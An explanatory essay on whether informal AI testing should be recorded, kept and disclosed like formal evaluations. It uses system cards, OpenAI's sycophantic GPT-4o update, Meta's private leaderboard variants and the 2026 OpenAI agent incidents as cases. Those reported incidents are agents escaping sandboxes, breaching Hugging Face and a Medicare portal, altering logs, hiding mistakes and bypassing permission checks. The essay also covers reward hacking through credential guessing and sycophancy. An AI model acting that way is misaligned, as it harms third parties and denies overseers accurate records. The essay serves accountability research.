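# Should exploratory internal testing of AI models carry the same record duties as formal evaluations?

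## What exploratory testing is and what a record duty asks

Companies that build large AI models test them throughout development to learn what a model can do, where it fails and whether it is safe enough to release. They publish part of this work in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its tests and their results. Much more testing happens inside the company, often informally, and some of it leaves no lasting record. Developers, regulators and courts therefore have to decide how much of the informal testing must be recorded, kept and handed over, and whether the rules should match those for planned tests.

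Exploratory testing means testing a model without a fixed plan or a required report. It includes informal red-teaming (trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses), scratch evaluations and trial runs. In a formal evaluation, the testers set the method beforehand, and the result goes into a release decision, a published report or a legal filing.

Developers sort their tests in similar but not identical ways. In its guidance for people who build products on generative models, Google distinguishes development evaluations from assurance evaluations. Teams run development evaluations throughout training to compare a model with its launch criteria, while a group outside the development team runs assurance evaluations for governance and review. Google treats red-teaming as separate from both and calls it "less structured in nature". Development evaluations fit the two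 definitions awkwardly because they are planned, but many of their results may inform only the next decision about training.

### One model and five tests

Suppose a company trains a model named Heron over four months. Every few days, its training system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training.

In the third week, a researcher wonders whether Heron has started guessing passwords when a login page blocks it. She writes twenty lines of code, sends forty prompts to the latest checkpoint, sees three guesses and closes the window. The script may survive in a notebook, a file that mixes code with its output, if she saved one. The server may also have logged her requests. Otherwise, only her memory of the test remains. Such small observations can matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model under two sets of safeguards)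 reports that some training environments had accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and that related cheating then spread to environments outside the training set. The company audited that part of the training mix and removed the faulty environments from later runs.

A month later six colleagues spend an afternoon attacking a newer checkpoint through the company's chat interface. The interface stores transcripts, the logs of a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning and actions in one run, for as long as its default setting allows. Afterwards, people look at a chat thread with the four or five best attacks pasted in. Nobody counted the failed attempts, so once the transcripts expire, no one can tell whether an attack succeeded one time in three or one in three hundred.

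Real developers leave similar records. After nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, criticised Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a co-author of the card replied that improvised prompts and "mini-evals" had been very informative, more so than a handful of big standardised tests, but much harder to document. By this account, the improvised material ran to tens of thousands of pages across internal documents and threads on Slack, a workplace chat program. The team left some experiments out of the card, despite encouraging results, because it did not think them rigorous enough to offer as evidence of safety. The vast majority of the discussion behind Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 was also on Slack.

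Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, publishes less detail about red-teaming than about automated tests. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has a table of percentage changes for some of the automated safety evaluations, but only a paragraph of prose on human red-teaming, with no count of attacks or successes. The specialists who do the red-teaming pass "high-level findings" to the team that builds the model. The September 2026 card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* uses the same format.

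Meanwhile, software runs the same 500 prompts against every new Heron checkpoint and writes the score to a database. Because the score is saved automatically, this is the best-preserved testing in the model's history until the final weeks. But transcripts are bulky, and an automatic clean-up may delete them. It may also delete the checkpoint, and then nobody can repeat the test. The volume of transcripts is a real difficulty. For its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of evaluation transcripts, while its experts read hundreds by hand and used models to help review more.

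In the third month, the company starts a planned evaluation of Heron's ability to persuade. Two days in, an engineer notices that the grading program counts refusals as successes. The team fixes the grader and restarts the evaluation. The first attempt is now a discarded run, meaning a test or training run whose result no report uses, whether because it failed, a later run replaced it or the result was unwelcome. The only records of it are a bug ticket and a half-filled folder on a shared disk.

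Errors of this kind are common. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests Anthropic's models, found that some runs in earlier system cards were labelled "without thinking" even though the models could reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic disclosed the mistake and published figures with the right settings. An outsider can properly check this explanation only if the records of the faulty runs still exist.

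Finally, the company runs the repaired evaluation on the version of Heron it plans to release. This time it writes a protocol, archives the transcripts, names the reviewer and adds a line about the evaluation to the system card.

### Four duties and four audiences

A record duty can mean any of four things. A duty to capture requires someone to write down the result when the test happens. A duty to retain requires the company to keep that record for a set time. A duty to report requires the company to tell someone without being asked, and a duty to disclose on demand requires it to hand over the record when someone entitled to see it asks.

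The company behind Heron can have one of these duties without the others. If a rule requires it to log every automated check but sets no storage period, it may delete the logs the next morning. Another rule might require it to keep the transcripts of the red-teaming afternoon for five years without disclosing them to anyone. A rule that dangerous findings must go to a regulator within days would require it to report a bad persuasion result, but a one-page summary could be enough, even after the transcripts had been deleted. A court may order the company to produce everything it has on password guessing, but if the researcher saved nothing and the server logged nothing, the company can truthfully reply that it has nothing to produce. A company can disclose only what was captured and kept, so a strict disclosure rule without a capture rule favours companies that record little.

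A record duty also needs to define what counts as capture. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), describes failures that the final answer does not reveal. An agent may claim to have used a tool that it never called, or break a workflow rule and still produce a plausible result. A log of Heron's scores and final answers would not show either failure.

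A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned the duty to report, and it could have arisen even if Google had kept a perfect record of every test. In April 2025 Google told Fortune (2025) that it had conducted development and assurance evaluations before the model's release, and that model cards were "forthcoming". A week later it had still not published any. The card it later released was six pages long, and at least one governance expert called its information on safety evaluations "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a more detailed technical report later.

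It also matters who can see the records. The first readers are the company's own safety staff and any internal auditors who report to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a range of access for such auditors, from policy documents to internal testing outputs, evaluations and logs. They note that access to technical material gives better assurance but creates a larger security risk.

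Regulators and the public are both outside the company, but regulators can keep information confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes high-level or redacted summaries for the public and fuller detail for regulators and trusted third parties. The paper covers models that developers use for their own research and engineering, but the same division would work for test records. It argues that one benefit of disclosure is a record against which others can check later claims. It weighs disclosure against the loss of trade secrets and the chance that adversaries, or misaligned models, could use the details to get round safeguards. A court differs from both regulators and the public because it usually becomes involved after the harm and can ask for chat threads that nobody wrote for outside readers.

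Even a developer that is trying to be open may publish less than its staff know. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal Slack channels and had it compare a draft of the 2026 alignment assessment with the discussions there. The review rated the draft as accurate, with reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". One reservation concerned an incident in which the new model had read files outside its sandbox, the sealed environment for a test. Internally, the company had grouped this incident with two other observations that the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic answered that external partners had made those observations, that it needed third-party approval to describe them, and that it thought them less concerning than the incident it did report. The review is weak as independent evidence because the company's own model produced it on the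 company's instructions. But without the saved chats, the model would have had little to compare the draft with.

### Why the line between exploratory and formal moves

Laws in Europe, California and New York already require developers to document some of their risk assessment. Any rule that treats exploratory tests differently needs a way to identify them, which is hard because a test's category can change after developers have run it.

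An exploratory test can inform a decision even if it had no plan and no report. With the password script, for example, a manager might ask at a meeting whether Heron still guesses credentials. The researcher reruns her forty prompts, sees no guesses and says so, and the company moves on to the next stage of training. Sometimes teams formalize exploratory tests deliberately. *Human-on-the-Bridge* argues that red-teaming is often episodic and that teams should turn one-off discoveries into tests they can repeat on each version. Without a record of the original session, nobody can later see what the repeatable test left out.

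The relabelling problem is the opposite move, in which a team reclassifies a formal evaluation as exploratory after seeing the result. Suppose the repaired persuasion evaluation puts Heron above the company's danger threshold. Every evaluation has flaws, and a team close to its launch date will probably find one, such as a simulated audience that was too gullible. The team calls the run a pilot, changes the prompts and reports the second score. The flaw may be real. But if record duties apply only to formal evaluations, the pilot is now exempt, and an outsider cannot tell whether the team was making an honest correction or a convenient one.

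Anthropic published the results of a test that a less candid company could have called exploratory and kept private. In simulated influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 with reduced harmlessness training had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, against 24.0 and 23.5 for the equivalent variant of Mythos 5. Those scores fell within the range that the company associates with Tier 2, the higher of its two thresholds for harmful manipulation. It classed the result as inconclusive because the model scored at or near the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated users. Readers can judge those reasons for themselves, since the scores are published alongside them.

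The label "exploratory" is also a poor guide to whether a developer will publish a test's results. Google DeepMind applied it to the misalignment row of its safety table for Gemini 3 Pro, but still published the results. The model solved three of eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges.

Repeated testing adds a statistical difficulty. nostalgebraist objected that a developer which tests many checkpoints, adjusts the training and stops when one passes will always end up with a model that passes, whatever the model is like. In the Heron example, if a flawed checkpoint had a 10% chance of passing by luck and the company tested twenty of them independently, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. Someone who saw only the final pass could not know about the other attempts.

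Two co-authors of the Claude 4 report disputed that this described their work. One did not think the team had iterated very hard against its alignment assessment, but granted that the same worry applies if a company keeps adjusting a model until its best red-teamers fail. The other argued that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up earlier in training, and that the team had also looked at early checkpoints. That argument may well be right about Claude 4, but it relies on superseded runs, so checking it requires their records.

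### Three answers

There are three main positions on how far record duties should extend to exploratory testing. They differ in what they would ask of a developer:

| Position | Capture and retain exploratory tests | Report them unasked | Disclose them on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same duties | As for formal evaluations | As for formal evaluations | As for formal evaluations |
| Formal evaluations only | No duty | No duty | No duty |
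| Graded duty | Broad duty | Depends on how serious the finding is | Depends on how serious the finding is |

The best reason for imposing the same duties is that the developer decides which tests to call exploratory. If both kinds of test carry the same duties, developers gain nothing by relabelling a formal evaluation as exploratory after a bad result. Staff may also learn most about a model from informal tests, in which case a record without them omits much of what the company knew.

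Supporters of limiting the duty to formal evaluations can point out that fixing a method in advance lets outsiders assess what a result means, while a transcript from a half-working script on an abandoned checkpoint may mislead everyone who reads it. Researchers also need to be able to try things without writing each note as if it will be used in a lawsuit, and a duty to keep bad results might discourage them from looking for them.

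A graded duty is based on the different burdens of the four duties. Software can capture and store most test logs without anyone judging their importance, whereas reporting and disclosure take staff time and can expose trade secrets or ways around a safeguard. A broad duty to keep records preserves evidence whose importance nobody could see at the time. Who else must learn of a finding then depends on how serious it is.

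## Two AI releases where test results were discounted or left out

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday its staff could see that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. That night staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given before every conversation), and on Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

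OpenAI explained itself twice. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company blamed its own focus on short-term feedback from users. It did not mention that some of its testers had had doubts before the launch. Readers learned that three days later, from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which also describes the checks that an update goes through:

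| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | "Generally looked good" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harms by a malicious user, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No separate result published, but OpenAI runs these checks before the A/B test |
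| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of real users | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testing by hand | How the model feels in conversation, judged by experienced staff | Some disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt "slightly off" |

OpenAI calls the experts' sessions "vibe checks" and contrasts them with its "formal evaluations". The only warning came from these sessions, which were exploratory testing. None of the planned tests covered sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of its pre-launch review.

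The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. The update had added a new reward signal, a score that steers training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. Because the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings, among other measures, a model trained to improve them was likely to do well on it.

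OpenAI decided to launch the update because it had done well in automated evaluations and A/B tests, even though a few experts felt uneasy about it. The company later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting those results overrule the experts' vibe checks.

That may be a little hard on OpenAI. The testers had not named sycophancy, although staff had already been discussing it as a risk. How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often they felt it. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Ignoring the testers was defensible if they had complained about the tone of every update, but reckless if they had never done so before. Records of their comments on the earlier updates, if any exist, would help to settle this. OpenAI has not published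 how many experts tested the April version, what they wrote, or whether it kept their notes.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to give informal findings more weight. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and would block one based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its review, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before launch, and list known limitations with smaller updates. None of this requires testers to write down informal findings or the company to keep them, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had honoured its promises.

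The update was also too small a release for OpenAI to publish much about its tests. OpenAI wrote system cards for "big new launches", and it had expected this change to be so subtle that it did not announce it in advance. A record duty that applied only to releases with a system card would not have covered the update.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta released its Llama 4 models in the same month. Its testing produced proper scores, but the public saw few of them. Meta had entered unreleased versions in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses against others. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of the votes.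 Developers could test private versions under code names, and LMArena published scores only for publicly available models.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Because LMArena removes private tests from the data it releases, the team also collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models to identify themselves. From the answers, the team attributed 64 private models to ten providers and left another 14 unidentified. Meta had 27, Google ten and Amazon seven. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

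The attributions are approximate, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Answers from a model code-named kronus named Meta or its Llama models 73 times, but the team recorded only one such answer from unicorn-engine-4. Such answers can also be wrong, as when some of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. Several of the researchers also disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Still, a few misattributions would not change the overall finding much. According to the abstract for the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 private variants made one model public, and it ranked second.

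The researchers never saw the private scores, so they used simulations to estimate the benefit of picking the best of many variants. In one simulation, testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper still gives an older, larger figure of about 100 points for ten variants. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could test several versions and publish the best, while the stronger family's developer submitted only one.

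They also ran two small experiments on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators wrote that they had published their policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. They said they had helped Cohere itself test nine since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. They also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. Their response to the simulation addressed an earlier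 version, which had put the gain at 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on that version, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this width determined the result. LMArena put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

Both sides have a point about the identical copies. The 17-point gap between them is well within the noise, as LMArena wrote, but it was still enough to move a model four places. A developer that submitted two copies could have kept the higher-ranked one.

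Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit the number of variants, for instance to three at a time. LMArena made a narrower promise to label a released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It did not promise to publish the scores of unreleased variants. Capture and retention were not the problem, since the leaderboard routinely collected votes and computed scores, but there was no duty to report those scores.

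### The arithmetic of picking a result

A model's test score is its true level plus an error, which on the leaderboard comes from chance in which visitors voted on which answers. Singh and colleagues approximate the typical size of this error, called the standard error, as 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so 1,200 votes give a standard error of about 10 points.

Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and that each gets a score with a standard error of 10. About half will score too high and half too low. The best of them will almost certainly be too high, because the chance that all 27 fall below their true level is one in 134 million. On average the top score is 2.0 standard errors above the truth, or 20 points. (The shortcut formula in the paper, the standard error times √(2 ln *N*) for *N* variants, gives 26 points, but it is an upper bound and runs high for numbers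 this small.)

In a safety test the developer hopes for a low score, and repeating the test makes it more likely that one will occur by chance. If a model is exactly at a danger threshold, so that each run is equally likely to fall on either side, one run gives a reassuring result half the time. With five independent runs, the chance of at least one reassuring result is 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 97%. A drug maker that retests a batch until it passes gains the same advantage.

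| Independent runs | Average error in the best score (standard error of 10 points) | Chance of at least one reassuring result (model exactly at the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 6 points | 75% |
| 5 | 12 points | 97% |
| 10 | 15 points | 99.9% |
| 27 | 20 points | Almost 100% |

Selective reporting is less likely to make a model look safe when it is clearly dangerous. If the true level is one standard error above the threshold, five runs still have a 58% chance of producing at least one reassuring result. At two standard errors, the chance drops to 11%. The practice therefore does most harm in close cases, where the release decision is also likely to depend on the test.

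These figures assume that the runs are independent. Five runs that use the same prompts and the same faulty grader share much of their error, so the chance of at least one lucky result is below 97%. If they share all their error, the chance is 50%, the same as for a single run.

Most of the dispute over the leaderboard comes from real differences between variants. If 50 identical variants receive 3,000 votes each, the top score should be about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure of 11. If the variants' true levels also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one example from Singh and colleagues, the top score will exceed the family's average by about 47 points. About 43 of those points reflect real quality, and only about 4 are luck. LMArena therefore has good reason to say that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Similarly,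 a company that tests ten checkpoints for safety and chooses the safest has done something useful, as long as the public gets that checkpoint. Singh and colleagues note that on Chatbot Arena, the version on the leaderboard could differ from the one customers received.

Fresh data can remove the luck. But if a leaderboard pools 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the original error remains, so the new votes must be scored separately. To get fresh data for a safety evaluation, the developer must choose the version first, then rerun the test and publish the result, whatever it is. This works only if the developer does it once, so outsiders still need to know how many attempts were made.

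Knowing how many times an evaluation was run is useful even without the other scores. For example, an evaluation might have a danger threshold of 50 and a standard error of 3. If a developer runs it five times on one model, gets 52, 49, 55, 47 and 51, and publishes only the 47, the model seems comfortably below the threshold. A reader who learns that 47 was the lowest of five scores can work out that the lowest of five is on average about 3.5 points below the true level, and so estimate the model's level at about 50.5. A reader with all five scores can average them and get 50.8.

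The average makes sense only if the five runs measured the same thing. If the team repaired the grader after the third run, the first three scores belong to a different test. If it retrained the model before the fourth, the 47 may come from a safer model. Readers need to know what changed between runs, why the team discarded each one, and whether it gave the reason before or after seeing the score. Reporting only the number of runs can also be unfair. A careful team may run a script 200 times to get it working while a careless team runs it twice, and the count would make the careful team look as if it had kept rerunning the test to get the score it wanted.

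### What two system cards of 2026 report

Developers now voluntarily report some of what they find outside their planned tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on pilot use by its own staff. Monitoring found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic also reports that the model expressed distress during training slightly less often than other recent models did. The company included the sandbox incident from external testing "for transparency", although it rated the severity as low.

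Anthropic put the permission cases at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This rate covers everything the monitors examined, so it does not depend on choosing a favourable run, though it counts only the cases they caught. Selection is harder to rule out for the evaluation results. Anthropic explains that the results in the card come from the final checkpoints unless it specifies otherwise. That explanation does not include how many earlier checkpoints went through the same evaluations, or how many times the company ran an evaluation on the final one before it had the published figure.

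In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes how it turns informal attacks into planned tests. The company checks each new model against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) found in earlier rounds of testing. For longer conversations, it built automated attackers from internal red-teaming exercises. It reports these results by the number of attempts, and a model given *n* attacks succeeds only if it withstands all *n*. This is a good way to report repeated attempts, because a model that resists 99% of single attacks would withstand 100 independent ones only 37% of the time.

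However, the count covers only the attacker's attempts, not how often OpenAI ran the whole evaluation or on which versions of the model. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The large number of tasks makes the result of a single simulation precise, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had run others before it.

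OpenAI also keeps a public log of changes to the card. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publication, it replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Two weeks before that, it had removed a plot comparing how often models reason about being graded or monitored, "to reduce confusion". Without the log, few readers would have noticed either change. But the HealthBench entry doesn't give the old scores or explain the mistake, so readers can't tell from it whether the correction improved or worsened Astra's results.

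Outsiders would need fewer of these details if they could repeat the tests themselves, because repeated tests would soon expose a lucky score. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that they often cannot. Several of the strongest benchmark results in that earlier card depended on internal testing software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. Simula's reviewers also found that Anthropic had reported declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. They found similar practices in OpenAI's and Google's cards, but judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into its training data.

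## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 and the records investigators had

Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's designers had not intended, and agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the main message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt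 works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The test had fixed tasks and an automatic scorer, like a formal evaluation. But according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and the outside investigators, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A model that nobody outside the company will use does not need a system card. The public would probably never have heard of these runs if the agents had stayed in their sandboxes, yet the transcripts became the main evidence of what happened.

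OpenAI already had some warning in its own records. An internal team had seen models reach the open internet from their sandbox in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The company finally learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The volume of data may have been part of the problem. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts in other states quoted a Reuters report that the company's evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

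### What the investigators could see

On 29 July, OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. That period left out May, when agents in training had already begun using unsanctioned message boards, and the days after 13 July, when the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The narrow scope let the investigators publish within a month, but it left out most of the records that would best show what OpenAI could have known beforehand.

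On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way are useful for following the attack, but they can't show how many agents saw the message board without joining it. After the investigators noted in a draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for any contact with the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

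The wider data changed the findings. On their third visit, Wijk and colleagues learned that a name that recurred in the messages was the name of an agent, usually one that had been organising much of the others' work. They had first thought it referred to a phase of a large project. The investigators also concluded from the messages and the agents' written reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The usual explanation of the attack, which the attorneys general had given in writing on 3 August, was that the agents meant to steal an answer key.

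Even the larger set had gaps. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its working environment was reset, and an unknown share stopped early. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. This coverage is enough to describe what most agents did, but it is weak evidence that no agent did a particular thing. Some agents also communicated outside the board, though the investigators thought this was a small minority of the traffic.

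The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the time and computing power available, so the investigators worked out their own method on the second visit. They warn on their charts that the times may be slightly wrong. Anyone asking whether staff could have stopped an attack needs to know the order of events, even though the minute at which an agent acted doesn't affect a benchmark score. The agents had also altered some of the records, which tamper-resistant logging is meant to prevent.

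The three investigators also could not read everything they had been given, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. They had no access to the prototype, so they could not rerun the tests. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either.

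OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the published version to 30. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

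METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators acknowledged being "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter. The concern arose because OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, and it or any other developer could refuse next time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require it for sufficiently severe incidents. OpenAI did share over a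 thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and the investigators found its staff forthcoming.

METR had already called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those researchers would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In May 2026 METR had published 44 incidents in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions.

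*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a proposal for investigating such events, recommends that developers retain certain information and give it to investigators on request. It lists activity logs among the useful records. A retention duty worded that broadly would have preserved the activity logs OpenAI had in July, but it would not have filled their gaps or supplied the missing times.

### Incidents that came out months later

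In September, outsiders uncovered another incident without using OpenAI's records. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible and that it had not disclosed the incident publicly. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had signed a European code with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident did not clearly fit either category.

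On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that put files on public websites without asking, looked for leaked credentials or hid mistakes. Some of this happened during training, which no evaluation report would have covered. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*.

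In one June incident, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, from a separate suit by four advocacy groups against OpenAI and four other AI companies, also describes the breach. The complaint cites news reports for this and three similar incidents because the groups do not have the companies' logs.

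OpenAI's new procedure, which it announced with the six cases, starts when an employee flags a suspected incident. Safety and alignment staff then put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI promises to publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, with no fixed number of days in the announced terms, and possibly after an initial notice |

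An employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The scheme is voluntary. Its duty to report depends on what staff found, not on the kind of test they were running, so a case from an abandoned training run qualifies as readily as one from a formal evaluation.

The deadlines are much shorter than the delays of 2026, but they help only once somebody has noticed and flagged a case. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that it had previously lacked sufficient security controls to catch such incidents, which may explain some of the late disclosures. The slower track is mainly for complex cases involving third parties, so the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would probably have gone there. In such cases, an early announcement might expose a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed, which is a good reason to delay publication but not to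 delay telling the victim.

### What the states demanded

The fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve eleven categories of material. One covered everything about any "current or past" evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced exploitation. Others covered the unreleased model, earlier intrusions and any concerns about the safeguards around testing. The attorneys general warned that if the matter went to court, OpenAI could face spoliation sanctions, which are penalties for losing or destroying evidence, if it had failed to preserve the material.

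Alabama then issued the Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which demanded all documents about the testing that led to the intrusion, all materials about the unreleased model and all materials about past or current evaluations of the same kind. It defined documents to include drafts, notes and every differing version. The demand applies equally to records of informal and formal tests if they fall within a request. OpenAI also had to describe any relevant document that no longer existed and say who had destroyed it, when, how and why. This would be hard to do for test logs that software deletes automatically, unless the company also keeps a list of what the software deleted.

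Taken literally, the demand for all materials about a model might cover every transcript it ever produced, far more than the 1,300 that had overwhelmed three investigators and their AI assistants. Alabama also asked for the name of everyone at OpenAI who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* noted that the request had no date limit. Staff may hesitate to put concerns in writing if they expect a state to collect their names, although the earlier letter, which Alabama also signed, had told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. OpenAI responded that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report and publish its findings, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

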